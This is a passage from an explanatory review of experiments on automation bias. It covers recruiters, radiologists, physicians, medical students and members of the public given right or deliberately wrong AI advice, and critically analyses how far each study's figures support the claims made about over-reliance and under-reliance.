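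| **Had seen it fail once** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Only 5% of the students who had seen one failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had seen none. The students who had seen a failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) and kept doing so throughout, even though their stated trust in the system had largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. These results support showing users some failures during training. They also fit the idea that people check a system more carefully if they know from experience that it makes mistakes.

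The number of consecutive correct diagnoses had no significant effect. If trust gradually reduced checking, students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis more often after 20 correct ones than after five, but those who had never seen a failure accepted it slightly less often. Manzey and colleagues paid each student €70, and a mistake put no one's air supply at risk. The groups were also small, and two hours may be too short for habits to form. The paper points out that such effects usually develop over months or years at work.

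Short sessions also make it difficult to study deskilling. In the first experiment, all the students finished by working manually. Those whose system had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level steady than at the start, while those who had kept doing the repairs themselves had improved. Fault diagnosis did not suffer. The researchers suspect that the loss of skill would be greater in real use.

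The research group's results also vary widely. In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. If the share of people who notice a wrong diagnosis can differ this much between similar participants using similar software, a single laboratory figure can't predict that share in a hospital.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

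To test his model's prediction that better advice can produce worse decisions, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. He paid the recruiters their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, which gave them more reason to be careful than most laboratory volunteers have.

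He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without advice or with a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them roughly how accurate it was. They all first assessed four applications without advice, then practised on eight more under their assigned condition, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they assessed without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

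The figures below for recruiters with a system add Dell'Acqua's estimate of the difference each system made to the average for recruiters without one. The score in the third row also reflects recruiters' confidence, and ranges from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a right decision made with extreme confidence.

| | No system | 75% system | 85% system | Perfect system |
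|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Popular accounts have exaggerated these results. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Recruiters with either imperfect system made more correct decisions on average than those with no system, although only the gain from the 75% system was statistically significant. The gap between the two systems was one percentage point, and a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. The gap was larger on the confidence-weighted score, but its p-value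 was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controlled for. The evidence that better advice made recruiters perform worse is therefore a borderline result on a score that depends partly on how sure they felt.

The groups differed much more clearly in how long they took. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group. Those with the 85% system spent about as long as recruiters with no system, so the difference arose because the weaker advice slowed people down, not because the better advice made them less attentive. Recruiters with the 75% system did not click significantly more often, which suggests that they opened about the same amount of information but spent longer thinking about it, much as the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had done. The weaker system may have kept them alert. It may also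 have disagreed with them more often, and people need time to settle a disagreement.

The paper does not report how often recruiters caught the system's errors, but the table allows a rough estimate. In every 100 applications, the 85% system gave about 15 wrong recommendations. Recruiters followed it 74 times and were right 74 times, so they must have caught about half of those errors and rejected about 18 of the 85 correct recommendations. They therefore made more than twice as many mistakes by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice. This suggests more under-reliance than over-reliance, although the experiment is famous as a warning about over-reliance.

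The same calculation for the 75% system gives a catch rate above 90%, along with about 23 rejected correct recommendations. The catch rate would then fall steeply from the weaker system to the stronger one, as the model predicts. But people who were right only 72% of the time on their own seem unlikely to have spotted nearly all of a system's mistakes, so these estimates should be treated with caution.

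The benefit of the weaker system came mainly from the roughly 70% of recruiters who described themselves as having considerable experience. With the 75% system, they were right 3.1 percentage points more often than similar recruiters with no system, compared with 1.0 point more often with the 85% system. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 points with the 75% system and 2.5 with the 85% system. When the advice was perfect, experienced recruiters were right about 84% of the time and less experienced ones about 87%, because the experienced recruiters overruled it more often. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is excellent. That is plausible, but only 49 less experienced recruiters remained in the analysis, about 12 per condition, which is too few to establish a difference of two or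 three points.

The paper's abstract also reports that recruiters with the weaker system improved as they learned to work with it. The detailed results give this little support. These recruiters' advantage over recruiters with no system was 3.3 points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 points in the second.

### Would the software have done better alone?

Collins instead concludes from the experiment that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, rather than try to keep them attentive. Recruiters using the 85% accurate system were right only about 74% of the time, worse than the system would have done alone. Those using the 75% accurate system did about as well as it would have done alone. Collins adds that research comparing statistical and human predictions commonly finds that a good algorithm improves a person's decisions, but that the two together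 still do worse than the algorithm alone.

Dell'Acqua is right about this task, because a test score determined the correct answer and the better system predicted it more accurately than the recruiters could. He gives some reasons why a real employer might still want a person involved. For example, applicants can tailor their CVs to get past screening software, and some websites help them do it. A recruiter may also have information about a job that the software lacks. The experiment could not measure either advantage, because the recruiters had to ignore everything except mathematics.

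Collins's point also limits how far the experiment applies to medicine. On their own, these recruiters were less accurate than either system at judging mathematical ability from a CV. A radiologist who can find most of the cancers that software misses could lose much more accuracy by checking less.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate, because the treatment was weak and the p-value was close to the cut-off. He thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate. Agarwal and colleagues' findings fit that expectation, since the online fact-checkers they studied put in less effort but were no less accurate.

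Collins also objects to how Dell'Acqua described the systems. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that people hardly distinguish between 75% and 85% accuracy, and that the wording may have influenced recruiters instead. Recruiters did respond to something, since they followed the better system's advice much more often. If the wording was responsible, an employer might keep recruiters alert by describing a good system more modestly instead of using a worse one. Collins proposes repeating the experiment with different combinations of wording and accuracy to find out.

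The recruiters had little chance to judge the systems' accuracy for themselves. In eight practice applications, a system with 85% accuracy would typically be right about seven times and one with 75% accuracy six times, a difference too small to notice reliably. The experiment therefore mainly tested how people behave when someone tells them that a system is good. A radiologist who has used accurate software for two years has instead learned to trust it from thousands of correct answers.

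## Experiments that give specialists wrong advice

Accurate systems rarely make mistakes, so researchers often give specialists wrong advice on purpose to see how they respond. They collect cases with known answers, such as mammograms from women whose later biopsies settled the diagnosis, and ask specialists to judge each case with advice on the screen. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the researchers invented it or because they chose cases that a real system had got wrong. The specialists do not know which advice is wrong.

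The simplest analysis compares people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. A better one compares judgements of the same cases with and without the advice, because cases the system gets wrong may also be hard for people.

### Radiologists and a pretend AI system

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. They gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing what a breast image shows and helping doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

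| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong one more than half the time. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch had expected wrong advice to mislead less experienced radiologists but was surprised that it also affected highly experienced ones.

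The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Across the 40 mammograms, these figures imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. More than a third of the inexperienced group's mistakes came from rejecting correct advice, so both under-reliance and over-reliance contributed to their poor results.

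The radiologists saw advice for every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how they would have rated the same 12 without it. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right without advice, for example, correct advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The direction of their mistakes is better evidence that the advice influenced them. When the system suggested too high a category, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0 on a measure of bias towards the suggestion, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the very experienced.

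Some researchers measure automation bias more strictly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the system's wrong suggestion. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but a resident could still have reached the same wrong answer alone.

### Why the first ten suggestions were correct

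People who have never used a system have little reason to rely on it. Starting with ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason, much as a hospital system might give months of correct suggestions before making an error that matters. It also made the system look more accurate than it was. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten cases in a row right only about 3% of the time, so a radiologist who treated the first ten as a fair sample would have expected far fewer errors than the system went on to make.

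The experiment therefore resembles using a good system that suddenly gets worse, which can happen in practice. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warning that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so they could not measure how much the first ten suggestions contributed. Manzey and colleagues found that engineering students were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the system fail, which suggests that early experience matters.

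A more recent experiment found less deference with the same share of wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how a team led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team shifted 30% of a real system's suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the advice appeared first, the radiologists followed the altered suggestions 36% of the time. When it appeared only after they had given their own answer, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice 34% of the time. Answering first therefore gave them little protection. When the advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it more often than the most experienced pair (42% versus 30%), but two people per group is too few to measure the effect of experience.

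### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real mistakes made by commercial software. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans the software had raised a false alarm, usually by marking a harmless loop or widening in a blood vessel. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct examples to build their trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original images.

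The table shows how each group of three radiologists judged the falsely marked places. Each group made 30 judgements without the marks and 30 with them.

| Experience | Certain there was no aneurysm: without marks → with marks | Follow-up MRI recommended: without marks → with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

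The false alarms clearly influenced the inexperienced radiologists, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year at most. The changes in the other two groups were not statistically significant. The very experienced neuroradiologists seemed unaffected, but a group of three is too small to show that experts in general would be.

These results look better for experts than those of Dratsch and colleagues. One possible reason is that a neuroradiologist can inspect a marked spot and recognise it as a loop in a vessel, while a radiologist given a suggested BI-RADS category has nothing so specific to disprove.

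The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software. They read each scan about a minute faster, and the share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. That was 11 more aneurysms across the three of them, against 12 extra MRI recommendations for false alarms. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, but it would be worse with ordinary patients. Only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so even accurate software raises more false alarms than true ones.

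Radiologists may follow up a false alarm without believing it. Two of those in the experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many were also confident that the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and worried less about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment could not test that confidence, because the researchers chose scans for the software's correct findings and false alarms, not for aneurysms it had missed.

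### Cancers that the software did not mark

Two decades earlier, researchers in London had tested how professionals react when software misses cancers. They used an older kind of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked places on a mammogram that might show cancer and left the judgement to the reader. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) recruited 20 breast-screening professionals who had already used the software in a larger trial, where it missed roughly three in ten cancers. The new set of 60 cases looked similar, but the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers in it. The researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier trial so that the readers would not notice the change.

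The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so low that the researchers could not tell whether the missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they showed the same films without marks to 19 other professionals. That group found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had missed.

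The researchers added the second group after seeing the first results, so they could not assign people to the two groups at random. Six of the second group's 19 members were radiologists, compared with 12 of the first group's 20. If radiologists are better at the task than the other professionals, the true effect may be larger than the experiment showed.

The earlier trial had found no significant average effect from the software. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for effects that were not visible in the average. They could do this because the trial's 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the software's marks. They scored each reader's unaided ability as the share of cancers found minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who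 missed it without the software.

With the software, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or less than one extra cancer each. The six most able readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers when they used it, or about two fewer each. This fits the theory of checking, which predicts that good checkers can lose the most. It does not contradict the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better, because ability is different from experience.

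The result is also exploratory and concerns six people. The researchers set the group boundaries after examining the data, and readers who score best on one occasion tend to do less well on the next. The researchers thought this effect was small, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to the share of cancers found. The loss could plausibly have been between 3 and 26 points.

Readers who use newer software still miss more cancers when it fails to flag them. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy women it had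 flagged, 39% with the software compared with 21% without it.

Clauser, whose editorial accompanied the full paper, concluded that experienced readers judged the false alarms well but were vulnerable when the software missed a cancer. That makes sense, because without a mark, readers aren't shown where to look. But the readers recalled fewer women in both kinds of case, so they may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order may also have affected the results.

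The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. In the cases with missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, much as some of Manzey's students opened the readings that contradicted a diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis.

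Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, had already proposed that readers might require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose films carry no mark. They also suggested that dismissing false marks could use up the time and attention readers need for the rest of the image. This was a real burden with the older software, which placed about two marks on every case. This burden would cause omission errors even among people who distrusted the software, and the London team found that such errors could occur alongside open mistrust.

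*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This focus saves effort when the software marks the right place, but makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

### Wrong alerts and wrong diagnoses

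In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell and colleagues tested for both omission and commission errors. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, most of whom would have had training in safe prescribing. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the students had no alerts. For another three, the software warned them about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned them about a safe one.

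Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. They also withheld the safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false alert, compared with 7% without alerts. They had presumably read in the instructions that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that students should always check them against a drug reference built into the software.

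Many students may have followed the false alerts because refusing a medicine can feel like the cautious choice, but it can also leave a patient without necessary treatment. The false alerts may also have contributed to the omission errors. A student who removed the safe medicine could have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking for another, so the 78% may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone.

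Correct alerts reduced misses by more than wrong ones increased them. If the same rates held elsewhere, students would miss fewer dangerous medicines with the software than without it as long as it was right for more than about 41% of patients. A very accurate system could therefore prevent many errors even if its users rarely caught its mistakes.

Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference. In the flight simulations, by contrast, people caught a system's misses efficiently when they had nothing else to do. Competing tasks may matter less when people check a system by looking something up than when they check it by watching a gauge.

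In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

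Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed set. The difference was 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, physicians with the flawed set must have got about 62% of those cases right, so they usually either caught the error or had not relied on the advice.

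Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

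### A wrong label that survived contrary evidence

In a hospital, treatment results might eventually reveal that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from such results. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

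In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. Physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the labelled patients and 51 for the others, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

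The physicians' choices helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others received the drug. Anyone who compared total recoveries would have thought the label was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. Because of the label, about seven of the roughly 13 untreated patients in the low-sensitivity group did not recover but would have with the drug.

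In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. On average, each physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little chance to see that patients recovered just as well without the drug. The ratings for that group were close to 70 in both experiments, so many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

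Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their beliefs about the system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients.

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first, because they had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them that the system was experimental. In practice, doctors would know a patient's history and could ask colleagues. The researchers also relied on participants' own word that they were doctors. Within these limits, the experiments show that feedback does not automatically correct a system's error when the system also influences which treatments people try.

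### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors were far more common in these experiments than most hospitals would tolerate.

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong |
|---|---|
| BI-RADS suggestions (Cologne, 2023) | 12 of the last 40 suggestions |
| BI-RADS suggestions (Milan, 2026) | 30% of suggestions |
| Aneurysm marks (2025) | False alarms in 10 of 20 scans |
| CAD marks (London, 2004) | 20 of 30 cancers missed |
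| AI marks on mammograms (NHS readers, 2026) | 14 of 40 cancers missed and 14 of 20 healthy women flagged |
| Prescribing alerts (2017) | Wrong for 3 of the 6 patients with alerts |
| ChatGPT recommendations (2025) | Wrong in 3 of 6 cases |

The London researchers noted that their CAD software marked only a third of the cancers in their test, although an earlier evaluation had found it about 90% sensitive. High error rates make each experiment more informative, but they exaggerate the total harm. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on cancers that the software missed. If software missed only one cancer in ten, that loss would lower their overall sensitivity by about three points. A gain of about four points on the other nine would offset it.

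The effect on the catch rate is harder to predict. As in the flight simulations, frequent errors may have made people better at catching them than they would be at work. But the trust-building phases may have had the opposite effect, because they encouraged people to rely on systems that were about to become much worse. Pesapane's team regards its experiment as evidence of the direction in which wrong advice pushes radiologists, not of how often it would mislead them in screening.

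These experiments all used old images or invented cases, so no patient was at risk. Professionals may take less care when a mistake has no consequences, or more care when researchers are watching them. They also lack help they would have at work, such as earlier scans, a patient's history or a second opinion, and so may rely more on the advice. But legal worries could make them rely on it more at work, as they did for the radiologists who felt unable to ignore a mark. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical decision support often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't.

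Researchers found that wrong advice misled specialists in several tasks, with both invented and real errors, and some compared the same people's judgements of the same cases. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. That seems too cautious about whether wrong advice can mislead specialists, but it is right about the size of the effect in ordinary work, which these experiments cannot estimate.

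These experiments also cannot show that greater accuracy makes specialists more susceptible. The researchers compared right advice with wrong advice, or advice with none, but not a more accurate system with a less accurate one. To test the effect of accuracy, they would need to give similar radiologists systems with different error rates and then show them all the same mistakes. Hall reports that the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had little experience of using AI, yet they missed many more cancers when the software flagged nothing. Some over-reliance may therefore appear before specialists have used a system long enough to trust it.

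## Experiments that compare specialists with people outside the field

People who know little about a task stand to gain the most from good advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Orson Xu, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, thinks bad advice often misleads these people the most too.

Simple arithmetic suggests that wrong advice can lower a specialist's score more than a non-specialist's when both follow it equally often. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, and each switches to an adviser's answer half the time when they disagree. Alone, one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. Right advice corrects half of each person's mistakes, which raises the weaker person's score by 20 percentage points and the stronger person's by five. Wrong advice reverses half of their correct answers, which lowers the weaker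 person's score by 30 points and the stronger person's by 45. The weaker person would have to switch three-quarters of the time to lose as much as the stronger one.

Xu's claim therefore depends on non-specialists being much more willing to defer to the system. To test it, researchers need to know how both groups perform on the same cases without advice, with correct advice and with incorrect advice, but few experiments measure all three.

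### Moles judged by the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment with the public and another with doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*).

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system gave the right answer for ten photographs and the wrong answer for two. Participants judged every photograph twice, once with the system's answer and once without.

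The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the system. The basic version gave an answer and a confidence level. Each of the others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar pictures, or a plain-language explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each version changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the system showed | When it was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
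|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions that helped most when the system was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made people more willing to follow the advice but no better at judging it. The language model wrote reasons for whatever answer the system had given, so even wrong answers came with plausible reasons. For example, when the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Plain-language explanations caused a larger loss than the basic version, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

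The losses were larger than the gains, but this does not mean that wrong advice was more persuasive. People were right about 70% of the time on their own, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If their accuracy without advice was the same on both sets of photographs, the plain-language version corrected about 44% of their wrong answers and spoiled about 30% of their right ones.

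At these rates, people with plain-language explanations would do better than people working alone if the system was right more than about 61% of the time, and better than people with the basic version if it was right more than about 58% of the time. Adding a persuasive explanation to an accurate system could therefore be worthwhile if all mistakes mattered equally.

Across all four versions, the system raised people's accuracy in judging photographs of moles by about six percentage points overall, but by 11 points on harmless moles. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, people's ability to spot a melanoma can have improved by only about one point. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which would spare people worry and unnecessary appointments but save few lives. The system also roughly halved the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, from 3.2 points to 1.7.

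### Why the doctors had little to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, they entered up to three possible diagnoses using an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. The system was right about 79% of the time. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases on their own, compared with about 33% with the system. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

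The evidence that expertise protected the physicians is weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call the physicians resilient, or than Columbia DBMI suggests when it calls their expertise a firewall. People who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. For example, a physician who would have wrongly diagnosed eczema without the system might wrongly diagnose Lyme disease after seeing its answer. The system would have influenced the diagnosis, but the physician's score would be zero either way.

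The physicians would have put the right diagnosis first more than twice as often if they had copied the system. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere among their three in about 60% of cases, up from 16%, so many of them seem to have listed the system's suggestion second or third. This is sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and order tests before choosing a diagnosis.

A fairer test of expertise compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the system was right. Deferential participants were about seven percentage points more common among the students, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 13 points.

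Like the looser measures of over-reliance, this label includes people who would have got the same photographs wrong alone. The most deferential members of the public were the least accurate on their own (66% against 73%), which seems to support Xu's claim. But part of that gap comes from how the label is defined, because anyone who recognised a mole that the system got wrong did not get the label and was also likely to have a higher unaided score.

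### Seeing the advice first

In both experiments, some participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's, while others saw the system's answer first and then reconsidered the question with that answer hidden. Seeing the advice first increased the share of members of the public who were deferential by about eight percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who received plain-language explanations.

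Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. This may be wise, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They divided the physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 people in each, so an increase of 19 points amounts to about four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, perhaps because people who saw the advice first had a chance to reconsider without it. Answering first also gave little protection in Pesapane's experiment with breast radiologists.

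### Radiologists and other doctors with the same X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave the same cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a piece of advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system.

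Radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors with both right and wrong advice, but expertise did not narrow the gap between the two. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other doctors' accuracy was about 38 points lower. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42% of the other doctors, and 28% were right both times, compared with 17%. These shares imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice about half the time and the other doctors about 38% of the time.

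Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show which group gained or lost more from it. But it suggests that radiologists are better than emergency doctors at catching wrong advice, though still far from reliable.

The radiologists also rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI system had produced it, yet they followed it just as often. A hospital therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will catch a system's errors.

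*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which all the AI advice was correct and some X-rays had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists and by 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to establish that non-radiologists benefited more.

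In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' disease would come under control. With AI support, sensitivity rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 68% to 83% for the specialists and from 77% to 90% for the other doctors. However, the non-specialists in these experiments were doctors, who have much more medical knowledge than a patient at home.

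### The public with medical chatbots

The system that assessed skin photographs needed no other information, but people who consult a chatbot have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how people use chatbots for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two descriptions of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then listed the conditions they thought might explain it and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or their normal source of information, usually a search engine or a health website.

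The chatbots named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Fewer than 35% of these participants included a relevant condition in their final answer, and people without a chatbot had about 1.8 times their odds of doing so.

The drop from 95% to 69% happened before anyone could over-rely on the advice. The chatbots either lacked information or misinterpreted what people had written. The drop from 69% to below 35% was closer to under-reliance, because participants received a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer.

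Participants had some reason to struggle, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than they would have done by picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

In deciding what to do next, about 43% of participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. When given the full description, the chatbots recommended the right level of care only 56% of the time, so the experiment did not test accurate advice for this decision.

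Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models have much more medical knowledge. That should improve the advice people receive, but it will help less if people still leave out an important symptom. Someone in pain may describe it better than a volunteer who has only read about it, or may be too frightened to describe it well.

### A business problem chosen to mislead

Chatbots have also misled people working in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua also ran the earlier experiment with recruiters. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing instructions for it.

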